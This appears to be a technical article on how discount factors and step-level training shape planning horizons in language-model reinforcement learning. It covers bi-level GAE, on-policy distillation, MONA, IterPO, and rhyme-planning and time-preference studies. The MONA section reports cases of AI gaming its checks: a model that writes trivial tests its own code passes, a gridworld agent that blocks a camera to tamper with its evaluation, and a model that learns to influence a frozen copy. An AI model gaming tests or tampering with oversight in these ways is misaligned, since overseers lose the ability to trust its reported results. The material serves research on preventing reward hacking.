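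If a developer keeps the same γ when moving from tokens to turns, the horizon in turns gets much longer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues say they trained all three versions under identical settings. Their training examples for household planning average about 160 tokens per response. If γ were 0.99 in every version, for instance, a reward one turn later would keep 99% of its weight at the turn level but only 20% at the token level. Part of the gain could then come from a longer horizon rather than better estimates.

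If the developer instead uses γ_token = 1, the token-level version has the longer horizon. This is the case in *VETTA*, where the turn-level estimates have a discount of 0.95 and the token-level estimates have none. The token level also has λ = 1, which adds noise, while the turn level has λ = 0.95. A cleaner test would compare bi-level GAE at γ_token = λ_token = 1 with turn-level GAE at the same γ_turn and λ_turn. Both would then have the same horizon and would differ only in whether the critic assigns credit within a response.

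#### The robot experiments

After training on worked examples but before reinforcement learning, the model in *ERA* solved 47% of the unseen household tasks. Reinforcement learning with token-level advantages raised this to 48%, and with turn-level advantages to 60%. On the robot arm tasks, the model started at 32.3% and gained about 3 points with token-level training and about 11 with turn-level training. In both cases, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on using turn-level advantages.

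The samples are small, however. The household scores for each task type are all even percentages, which suggests 50 tasks per type. A 12-point gain across two unseen types would then be 12 tasks out of 100.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also trained the same starting model with the full *VAGEN* method. The trained model solved 33% of the unseen household tasks, fewer than it had solved before reinforcement learning. But the version of *ERA* that used bi-level GAE solved slightly more than 48%, so the advantage estimator can't be the main reason for the low score. *ERA* also rewards intermediate goals and penalises invalid actions, and removing these reward terms lowered its score from 60% to 46%.

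The full method in *VAGEN* also combines bi-level GAE with another change, a reward for correctly describing the surroundings and predicting the next state. Wang and colleagues report that a 3-billion-parameter model trained with this method scored an average of 0.82 over five tasks, and that the method consistently beat their basic version, which lacks both additions. This comparison shows that the two additions work well together, but not how much of the gain comes from bi-level GAE.

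#### Separating the parts of VETTA

Chen, Yang and colleagues ran a more detailed comparison on WebShop with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They varied which advantages trained the policy and which predictions the critic learned:

| Advantages used for the policy | Predictions learned by the critic | Purchases completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | 44.8% |
| Token | Both | 67.4% |
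| Turn | Turn | 68.0% |
| Turn | Both | 59.8% |
| Both, centred | Both | 72.8% |

Training the critic to predict at both levels raised the token-level result by 22.6 points, even though the policy never used the turn-level advantages. The turn-level target may give the shared part of the critic an easier signal to learn from. The turn-level policy did worse when its critic was trained at both levels, so the second task doesn't always help. The combined method beat the best single-level version by 4.8 points, much less than the 22.6-point gain.

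Each row is one trained model, which Chen, Yang and colleagues tested with one random seed. Where they give error bars, these come from repeated tests of the same model and leave out the variation between training runs. The result is also sensitive to α. At α = 1, the combined method solved only 59.7% of WebShop tasks, about the same as turn-level advantages alone with the same critic.

With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, the combined method led by small margins. It reached 95.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 94.3% for turn-level PPO, and 76.0% on WebShop, compared with 74.8% for token-level PPO. Some of this lead may come from the critic's size. The combined method's critic kept only the first two layers of the pretrained model, while the PPO baselines kept all 28, and in separate tests with the smaller model, the two-layer critic did better than the full one.

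The WebShop results also conflict. *Turn-PPO* found a small advantage for turn-level PPO, but in the *VETTA* experiments token-level PPO did slightly better at 1.5 billion parameters. Chen, Yang and colleagues rewarded only perfect purchases, while *Turn-PPO* reports average rewards, so the two papers may be measuring different skills.

#### The one test that varied the discount

Only *Turn-PPO* reports comparing several discounts at a single level. It varied γ_turn and λ_turn separately for Qwen3 with reasoning on WebShop, and found γ_turn = 0.99 and λ_turn = 0.9 relatively stable and close to the best. For token-level PPO, it fixed both parameters at 1 without a similar search. Turn-level PPO could therefore have benefited from tuning that the token-level version did not get, although their results differed by only 0.01 in this setting.

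The preferred discount is also very mild. The instructions in this environment allow ten actions, and at γ_turn = 0.99 a reward on the tenth turn keeps 91% of its weight when discounted back to the first. The effective horizon is 100 turns, ten times the length of the episode. Lowering a parameter from 1 to 0.95 would remove 37% of the final reward's weight over ten turns, although *Turn-PPO* says this change affects the first turn only slightly.

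The preferred λ_turn affects the estimates more. If the critic's predictions carry no information, the first of ten turns receives 35% of the final reward with γ_turn λ_turn = 0.891, compared with 91% if λ_turn were 1. The main practical benefit of counting in turns may therefore be that developers can lower λ to reduce noise while still giving early turns some of the reward.

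## Training with a horizon of one step

Setting γ to 0 between steps gives each step credit only for its own reward. Researchers call this myopic optimization. In the customer file example, guessing scores 0.6 and asking a clarifying question scores 0.3, so training favours guessing. But if an overseer expects the question to help in later steps and raises its score to 0.8, training favours asking, even though γ is still 0.

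When γ is 0, optimization ignores later rewards, so any foresight has to come from the source of the reward, which can be a stronger model, an overseer or a learned forecast of outcomes. Training with γ near 1 instead credits earlier actions with the rewards that follow, including those from results that nobody expected.

### A teacher that scores every token

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* uses a discount of 0 between tokens. The model in training, called the student, writes a response. A teacher model then computes how likely it would have been to write each of the same tokens, and each token gets the advantage

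Aₜ = log π_teacher(aₜ | sₜ) − log π_student(aₜ | sₜ)

Averaged over the student's choices, this is the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's.

Suppose the student has written "The answer is" and gives 42 a probability of 0.6 and 48 a probability of 0.3, while the teacher gives them 0.95 and 0.01. Then 42 scores 0.46 and 48 scores −3.4. The full stop that follows scores about zero because both models give it a similarly high probability. This assigns credit to the token that determines the answer, without waiting for the end of the response.

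Thinking Machines, an AI company, reports an example in which a student model was given a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated it as plain arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher model penalized the tokens that began misleading phrases, but not the wrong answer at the end, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

A discount of 0 works here because the teacher's probabilities already reflect where a token is likely to lead. A teacher that has learned to solve whole problems gives low probability to openings that usually fail. *From r to Q* (Rafailov et al.) supports this by showing that a model trained on rewards for whole responses can encode estimates of long-term value in its token probabilities. A student can therefore learn to plan many steps ahead through training with an effective horizon of one token.

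In theory, a discount of 0 still gives up the chance to steer the student towards solutions that it can carry out. An early token affects which texts the student has to continue, and some are harder for it than others. Suppose the teacher is equally likely to start a solution with algebra or with counting. The student can follow the teacher's algebra closely, with a total later divergence of 0.1, but its counting diverges by 2. At γ = 0, the student learns to choose each method half the time, as the teacher does. At γ = 1, the later divergence counts too, and the best policy chooses each method in proportion to 0.5 × e^(−later divergence), so it chooses algebra about 87% of the time. If the student can match the teacher everywhere, the two objectives have the same best policy.

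A higher discount factor would also make the updates noisier. Thinking Machines concedes that values above 0 are "more mathematically correct" but says they did not improve performance. It gives no figures, so it is hard to tell whether this would hold for other student and teacher models.

A practical benefit is that training can use unfinished rollouts. In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had already learned from 400,000 worked examples and scored 60% on the AIME 2024 competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% by imitating more worked examples would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. The result shows that a discount of 0 can be enough, although the comparison does not isolate the discount's effect.

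The student's average score can't exceed zero, which it reaches when it matches the teacher exactly. The student therefore learns the teacher's planning, including its flaws, and gets no reward for planning better.

### An overseer who judges each step

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) use a discount of 0 for a different reason. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. They focus on multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps. An overseer may find nothing wrong with any single step.

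Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains the policy to choose in each state s the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written rule. The approval must not depend on what the action led to.

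Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's objective gives the agent no incentive to control later states. In their diagram, an arrow runs from each quantity to those it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that quantity to a reward in its objective. In ordinary reinforcement learning, chains run from each action through all later states to all later rewards. Under MONA, the objective for each action includes only the current step's two rewards, so no chain to them passes through a later state. An agent that knows how to rig a later evaluation therefore gains nothing by preparing to do so now. It can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

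The proof is about the objective, but a learning algorithm may not follow the objective exactly. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some Q-learning agents cooperated at γ = 0 even though cooperating lowered the reward for that step.

#### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, using two-step programming problems. The model first wrote ten test cases for a problem, then wrote code to solve it. A second copy of the model checked whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The main reward for the code was the share of the model's own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests had a tenth the weight of the reward for the code.

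Gemini could already solve the coding problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by prompting it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution. They trained ten models with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten with MONA. Both groups got the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning used the reward for the code to train the earlier step of writing the tests.

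Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1 for correctness, and the model's code passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the first step has these returns:

| First step | γ = 0 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training led to trivial tests. After about 500 training steps, a model that had to write code to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, each with a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later models repeated one test and wrote code that returned a constant. The models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests not used in training. Both groups tried writing trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

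At γ = 0, thorough and trivial tests earn the same reward, so MONA removed the incentive to write trivial tests without adding one to write thorough tests. Gemini wrote thorough tests because it already tended to. If it had started out writing poor ones, the same approval would not have corrected it.

In another two-step experiment, a model made decisions on loan applications and was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality. Its decisions depended on nationality after ordinary training but not after MONA. A further experiment, with two agents bidding in repeated auctions, did not show whether MONA prevents collusion. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, but the agents explored collusion without settling on it.

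### Lengthening the horizon in a gridworld

Two-step language model experiments can't show what happens at intermediate horizons, so Farquhar and colleagues studied these in Camera Dropbox, a four-by-four grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent gains 1 reward for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going into the hole, so the intended behaviour is to push in one box. But the agent can first block the camera with a box and then push in both. Tampering always yields more reward over a full episode, because the second box adds 1 and an episode's moves subtract at most 0.5 (50 moves).

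The researchers computed the best policy for an agent that counts rewards only up to M steps ahead. MONA corresponds to M = 1. They used the value function of a policy that behaves as intended as the approval, sometimes adding random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer.

With perfect approval, the agent behaved as intended at M = 1 and tampered at long horizons. With noisy approval or none, it failed to push in any box at short horizons, behaved as intended at intermediate ones, and tampered at long ones. Without approval, it failed at short horizons because each move carried a penalty of 0.01 and the reward for a box was several moves away. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good results without tampering.

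A discount would have a similar effect. Suppose the intended solution pushes in a box on move 5, while tampering pushes in the two boxes on moves 12 and 18. Ignoring the penalty for moves, tampering has the higher return when γ⁷ + γ¹³ > 1, or γ above about 0.93. But a discount only shrinks the later rewards, whereas a limit of M steps removes them. For M above 1, rewards beyond the limit can still have an indirect effect, because the agent chooses its later actions partly for those rewards, which changes what an earlier action leads to.

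The safe range depends on how long the unwanted strategy takes. In a version where the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, it behaved as intended at longer horizons. A developer who doesn't know what strategies a model might find can't work out this range in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task with PPO. Agents trained with ordinary PPO learned to tamper, while those trained with MONA learned the intended behaviour. When MONA training started from a policy that always tampered, the agent unlearned the tampering about as quickly as a new agent learned the task. MONA can therefore work even when the agent has already discovered how to tamper.

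#### A reproduction with learned approval

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy already known to behave well, which a real overseer would not have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that approval with two small classifiers, one predicting the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of tampering. The reward was the difference between the two probabilities.

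| Training | Tampered | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from result files that the original team released, so they confirm the published figures but do not replicate the PPO training. The third row is new but weak evidence. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings once. He points out that an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to tamper. Longer training could have led to better performance or to tampering.

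The classifiers also weaken the case for MONA, because training them to predict tampering requires examples that someone has identified as tampering. The main attraction of the original method is that the overseer does not have to recognise the unwanted strategy.

### A learned forecast of outcomes

Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, use one-step training to pursue distant results more easily. They work mainly at Meta and train models for conversations whose success is clear only at the end, such as negotiations. Ordinary multi-turn training needs a partner who answers during training, and simulated users are hard to build well. Their method, IterPO, repeats four steps:

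1. Deploy the current model and record complete conversations.
2. Compute the discounted return that followed each of the model's responses, with γ_turn = 0.9.
3. Train a reward model to predict this return from the conversation so far and the response.
4. Train the language model on single responses with GRPO, using the prediction as the reward.

The last step treats each response as a separate problem with no later turns, so its discount between turns is 0, but the reward now includes a forecast of the later turns. In the customer file example, an accurate forecast at γ_turn = 0.9 gives 1.37 for guessing and 1.48 for asking, so single-turn training favours asking.

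The forecast estimates Q(s, a), the average return if the model gives response a in state s and the current policy writes all later responses. If a new policy's responses have at least as high an average Q as the current policy's in every state, the new policy does at least as well over the whole conversation. By assumption, replacing only the first response with the new policy's choice can't lower the average return. The same argument then applies to the second response, and so on to the end.

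Forecast errors weaken this guarantee. If every forecast is within ε of the true value and GRPO finds the best response to the forecasts, the new policy can be worse by up to 2ε/(1−γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss can reach 0.2. This is a worst-case bound, but it shows that a longer horizon requires more accurate forecasts.

#### What the horizon added

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on six negotiation tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on both sides. Only one side was trained, over four rounds of 400 conversations. They also ran the same procedure with γ = 0 in the second step, so that the forecast covered only the current turn. This is one of the few comparisons in which only the discount changes. The figures are average discounted returns on new scenarios:

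| Task | Before training | Forecast with γ = 0 | Forecast with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of second-hand goods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing items | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer with five issues | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project with five issues | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

The longer horizon helped most in dividing items and in the two negotiations over five issues. With γ = 0, only the model's last message in a negotiation can earn a reward, which trains it to close deals on good terms. That may be nearly enough for haggling over a price. When several issues are open, it also helps to ask early what the other side cares about, but asking earns no credit when γ = 0. The camping task doesn't fit this explanation, because it also involves several goods, yet the longer horizon did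 not help there.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. The score uses a discount of 0.9, which favors the version trained with that value. Each figure also comes from the best training round. After the last round, IterPO's score on the project task was 0.51, below the 0.55 of the version with γ = 0. With a smaller Llama model, the longer horizon nearly doubled the score on the project task, from 0.43 to 0.83, but made no difference on the task of dividing items.

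A run's settings can be misleading about its effective horizon, as in IterPO. Its GRPO stage is configured for single responses with no later turns, but the model trains with an effective horizon of up to 10 turns. The discount that sets this horizon is in the code that prepares the reward model's data.

### When the reward depends on what happens next

MONA and IterPO can have the same objective. Farquhar and colleagues show that if the approval is the value function of an expert policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert in every state, by the same argument that supports IterPO. They describe this as one step of improvement over the expert. IterPO takes such a step from the model's own policy, measures the results and repeats the process. With accurate forecasts and enough rounds, this approaches the result of ordinary multi-turn training, so it can also produce the strategies that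 MONA is meant to exclude.

In the loan task, a discount of 0 failed to prevent the unwanted behaviour once the reward depended on actual outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues kept the discount at 0 but had a frozen copy of the model complete the second step, and they used the quality of the copy's decision as the approval for the first step. Nationality again influenced the decisions. The model in training had learned to influence the copy, even though the copy could not adapt to it.

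They list ways of computing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis of the approval | What training can reinforce |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that the overseer could build on |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be to the agent | Steps whose benefit the overseer can see |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, forecasts the result | Also tricks that the predictor expects to succeed |
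| The overseer finishes the task, and the result counts | Also tricks that the overseer completes without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any trick that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

IterPO belongs near the bottom of this table because its forecasts come from real results of the model's own behaviour. Unlike ordinary training, it bases these forecasts on recorded conversations, which developers can read before each new round. A strategy that never appears in the records can be rewarded only if the reward model happens to generalise to it.

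After training, the model withheld its private values more often in negotiations, a strategy that no one had specified. It stated them in 57% of conversations about dividing items, compared with 71% before training. Keeping one's values private is legitimate in bargaining, but the forecast would have rewarded a deceptive tactic in the same way if it had led to better deals.

### The cost of a short horizon and its limits

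How much performance MONA gives up depends on the overseer. With perfect approval, the best one-step policy is also the best policy for the whole task. With no approval, the model may never learn the early steps of a long task, as in Camera Dropbox. Dr. Kernel's run with γ = 0 also produced worse first attempts. Between these extremes, the method excludes bad strategies but also good ones that the overseer can't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's Move 37, a brilliant move that expert Go players first thought was a mistake. An overseer who judged it the same way would have trained AlphaGo not to play it.

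For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, and advised developers to first get better at monitoring and detecting reward hacking. They think MONA would be useful for later systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate, or where even a few undetected failures would be unacceptable.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the test-writing task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer, and a chat model can flatter the user in a single response. MONA also removes only the incentive that comes from training, so a model may still act on long-term goals it already has.

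The developer chooses what counts as a single step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step when the agent receives a reward or a reply from its environment. A reasoning model may write 50,000 tokens and a complete program before then, which leaves room for an elaborate plan inside one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. With smaller steps, the overseer has to make more judgements and predict more steps ahead in each one, because more of the task remains.

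## How far ahead a language model plans before reinforcement learning

Pretraining has no discount factor, but it can leave a model with habits of foresight.

### What next-token prediction rewards

In pretraining, the model receives existing text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is −log of the probability it assigned to the token that actually follows, and training lowers the sum of these losses. The model then receives the actual token as input, whatever it predicted, which is called teacher forcing.

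In pretraining on fixed text, a model's prediction can't change what comes next. Suppose that after a certain opening, half of all texts continue with word A and half with word B. A is always followed by the same word, and B by any of 1,000 equally likely words. The loss on the second word averages 3.5, whatever the model predicted for the first. If the model raises the probability of A from 50% to 90%, its average loss on the first word increases from 0.69 to 1.20, and its loss on the second stays the same. A model that trained on its own writing, with a reward for predictable text, would learn always to write A. In pretraining, each prediction affects only its own score, so the best predictions would be the same at any discount factor γ.

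janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, calls this property consequence-blindness and separates it from two other kinds of short-sightedness. A model could fail to think about the future at all, or it could care only about the accuracy of its next prediction. Pretraining encourages neither. Predicting a strong chess player's next move is easier for a model that works out the likely replies. The loss on later tokens also shapes what the model computes at earlier ones.

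This happens because a transformer, the usual type of language model, computes internal states at each position, and later positions read them through a mechanism called attention. Write θᵢ for the parameters as used at position i (they are the same everywhere) and ℓⱼ for the loss at position j. The gradient is then

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve the current prediction, and those with j > i train the model to prepare for later ones. The terms are not discounted, so a token 500 positions later counts as much as the next one if both are in the same training sequence. The model's internal computation is therefore trained as if γ were 1, although its predictions have a horizon of one token.

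A model can do only a limited amount of computation at each position, so preparing for later tokens may reduce its accuracy on the current one. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* predicts that a model will do most of this preparation when the current token is easy to predict. After "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model begins retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

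In a comment on the post, Caspar Oesterheld explains why such preparation stays out of the text. Suppose a model must predict the 10th Fibonacci number, 55, and then the 11th, 89. It could write 55.0000000000034, storing the 9th number, 34, in the decimals to make the next sum easy. Training would remove this habit because the extra digits make the first prediction wrong, and the model then reads the true text instead of its own output. But training rewards internal states that help with both predictions.

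### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A language model's internal states can contain information about later tokens even if the model did not prepare for them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for such information. Under the pre-caching explanation, the model computes something that is useless for the current token but will help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the computation that best serves the current token also happens to help with later ones.

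"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" separates two explanations for why a model's earlier hidden states help it predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position because they will be useful at later ones. In the other explanation, called breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help later predictions. To separate the two, the paper trains models without the gradient terms that carry the loss at later positions back to earlier states. Later positions can still read those states, but training no longer adjusts the states to help them. The resulting increase in loss, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

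The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards pre-caching. The model read a series of random numbers and usually had to return the current one, but with probability p it had to return a sum of sines of the previous ten. A small network can compute the sum accurately only if it computes each sine as the number arrives. A network trained in the ordinary way learned to do so even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the stored values are never needed. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

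On ordinary text the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, so most of that benefit comes from breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the current token that also help predict later ones. In another test, a frozen ordinary model supplied the earlier states, and a second model only had to predict the current token. The second model's loss of 3.26 was only slightly lower than the ordinary model's, so preparing for later tokens had reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the current token very little.

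Pre-caching seems to matter more in larger models. In Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters up. These runs began from ordinary pretrained models, so part of the gap may come from disrupting computations the models already relied on. But janus describes the same trend in informal experiments with models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, without giving figures.

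GPT-2 and Pythia are base models, which have had only pretraining, so later tuning did not affect these results. Both are very small by current standards, and a 64-token sequence leaves little room to prepare for tokens far ahead.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets allow a more direct test, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvisation, where the model picks the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, from planning, where it picks the rhyme in advance and writes towards it. Planning requires the model to represent the rhyming word internally well before writing it, and that representation must influence the words leading up to it.

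In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

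Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words before the rhyme to suit "habit". In the carrot poem, interventions worked only at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Their method may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

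Open models show less of this planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to write a later word (forward planning) and also shapes the text leading up to that word (backward planning). They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct because "accountant" follows. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made the correct article less likely.

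In couplets, the same researchers found forward planning but little backward planning. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering it towards a different rhyme worked about 40% of the time. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from each steered line. The remaining words led to the new rhyme no more readily than the original line did. The models mostly wrote the second line without planning a particular ending, and retrieved the rhyme sound from the earlier text near the end. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

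*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested larger models by replacing the internal state at one position with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. Making this swap at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of samples from Gemma-3-27B, although this estimate rests on only five pairs of prompts. The swap had almost no effect on Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters or Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion. A simple classifier could still read the rhyme from the state at the line break in the largest of these, so the state contained information about the rhyme that the models did not use.

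*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering changed both the final word and the words before it. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as planning, since a model that represents only the required sound can be steered to a new rhyme without representing a specific word in advance.

Even when a language model plans ahead, the measured distance is short. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, their classifiers predicted a token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. These methods only test for a single word, though, so they could miss a plan for the structure of an argument or a program.

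It is also unclear how much of this planning comes from pretraining. Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's main experiments had all been tuned further after pretraining. They suggest that teacher forcing weakens the incentive to plan, because the model is given the correct "an" even if it predicted "a". In reinforcement learning on its own text, the model has to continue from the word it produced.

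### Imitating people who plan over years

A language model can write a ten-year plan even if it prepares only a few words ahead. People's writing records decisions whose benefits came years later, such as training for a profession or paying into a pension, and a model that predicts this writing well will reproduce those decisions. It can also write the plan one stage at a time, with each stage becoming part of the text from which it predicts the next.

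In the customer file example, a base model continuing a transcript of an experienced consultant would probably ask what counts as a duplicate, because consultants have learned that guessing wastes time and so ask such questions. The foresight comes from the consultant's experience, much as it comes from the teacher model in on-policy distillation with γ = 0.

An imitated horizon depends on whom the model is imitating. If the text so far, s, could come from several kinds of writer k, an ideal predictor gives the next action a the probability

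P(a | s) = Σₖ P(k | s) Pₖ(a | s)

Suppose patient writers choose a later, larger payment 90% of the time and impatient writers 20% of the time. If the prompt leaves both kinds equally likely, the model chooses the later payment 55% of the time. If the prompt mentions years of careful saving and makes a patient writer 95% likely, the figure rises to 86.5%. Only the model's estimate of who is writing has changed. A base model therefore has no single planning horizon, and its apparent patience should vary with the wording of the prompt and the persona it adopts.

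*How LLMs are and are not myopic* applies the same reasoning to power-seeking. A consequence-blind model that predicts power-seeking people will write power-seeking actions, but these serve the simulated person rather than the model. According to the post, this separation is not guaranteed, because a short-sighted training objective can still produce a model with its own long-term aims.

Consequence-blindness also weakens when the training text comes from language models, because the model may then be predicting text that depends on its own behaviour. A new model can also learn to plan across many turns through prediction alone, if the text came from models that reinforcement learning had trained to plan that way.

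### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Economists measure patience by offering people a smaller payment soon or a larger one later, and researchers have put the same choices to language models. Many of these studies assume hyperbolic discounting, in which an amount A after a delay of D days is worth

V = A / (1 + kD)

A larger k means less patience, and a payment loses half its value after 1/k days. No single γ matches the formula, because the proportion lost with each extra day shrinks as the delay grows.

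Early studies found that language models were impatient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) estimated how much GPT discounted money per year when prompted in different languages. The yearly rate was 172% to 195% in languages whose grammar marks the future weakly, which makes $100 in a year worth $34 to $37 now. In languages that mark it strongly, the rate was 195% to 221%, which makes the same $100 worth $31 to $34. GPT thus appeared more patient in the first group of languages, but both estimates were well above those for people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested delays from one month to 50 years and found that every model discounted more steeply than humans.

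A newer study, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite when it gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a payment had to be delayed by more than 200 days to lose half its value, instead of about 77. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model less patient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

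This reversal may not mean that models have become more patient, because the human benchmark also varies between studies. With k = 0.013, people would value $100 in a year at only $17, which is less than GPT's valuation in the 2023 study. That comparison extrapolates the formula to a full year, but it shows that whether a model counts as more patient than humans can depend heavily on which human figures a study uses.

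A fitted discount rate also means little if the underlying choices are inconsistent. A consistent chooser should pick the later payment more often as the premium for waiting rises, and less often as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this with later payments of about $25, $55 and $85. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern, and steering them towards sadness did not consistently produce it.

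Published discount curves may make language models look more consistent than they are, because some studies leave out inconsistent models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and larger amounts later, but it excluded models without a consistent curve from its main analysis.

The order of the options can also affect a model's choices, so *EconEvals* (2025) asks each question 20 times and swaps the options in half of the repetitions. It calculates an implied interest rate only if the model's choices are consistent enough.

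### Why a stated preference may not predict an agent's behaviour

A model has nothing to gain or lose when it answers a question about money, so its answer may only reflect what people usually say or what financial advice recommends. In *EconEvals*, the model chooses on behalf of a user, which is even closer to giving advice.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes a model that preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but chose the later payment when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. Discounting at a constant rate in this range would leave a payment with 2% to 6% of its value after a year. When asked why it had switched, the model explained how humans tend to value such rewards. That answer would fit a model imitating human preferences, but a model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example,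 told Lindsey and colleagues that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, but the computation they traced worked differently.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether a model's choices respect a deadline. They offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and said the money had to serve a purpose within one to five years. Only the first option could arrive in time, yet the model chose the second 47% to 53% of the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Its preference had been stable across orderings when there was no deadline, but that stability did not carry over to a problem that required using time to reach a goal.

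Of the 30 models in this test, only some of the leading commercial ones scored 95% to 100%. The smaller Claude models among them seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed when deadlines were longer.

Researchers could read the time horizon from Qwen3-4B-Instruct's internal states, so missing information was not the problem. Adding a suitable pattern to those states raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. The model's preference became clear only at the markers between the user's message and its reply. A base model continuing ordinary text has no such markers, so this part of the mechanism probably depends on training with conversations.

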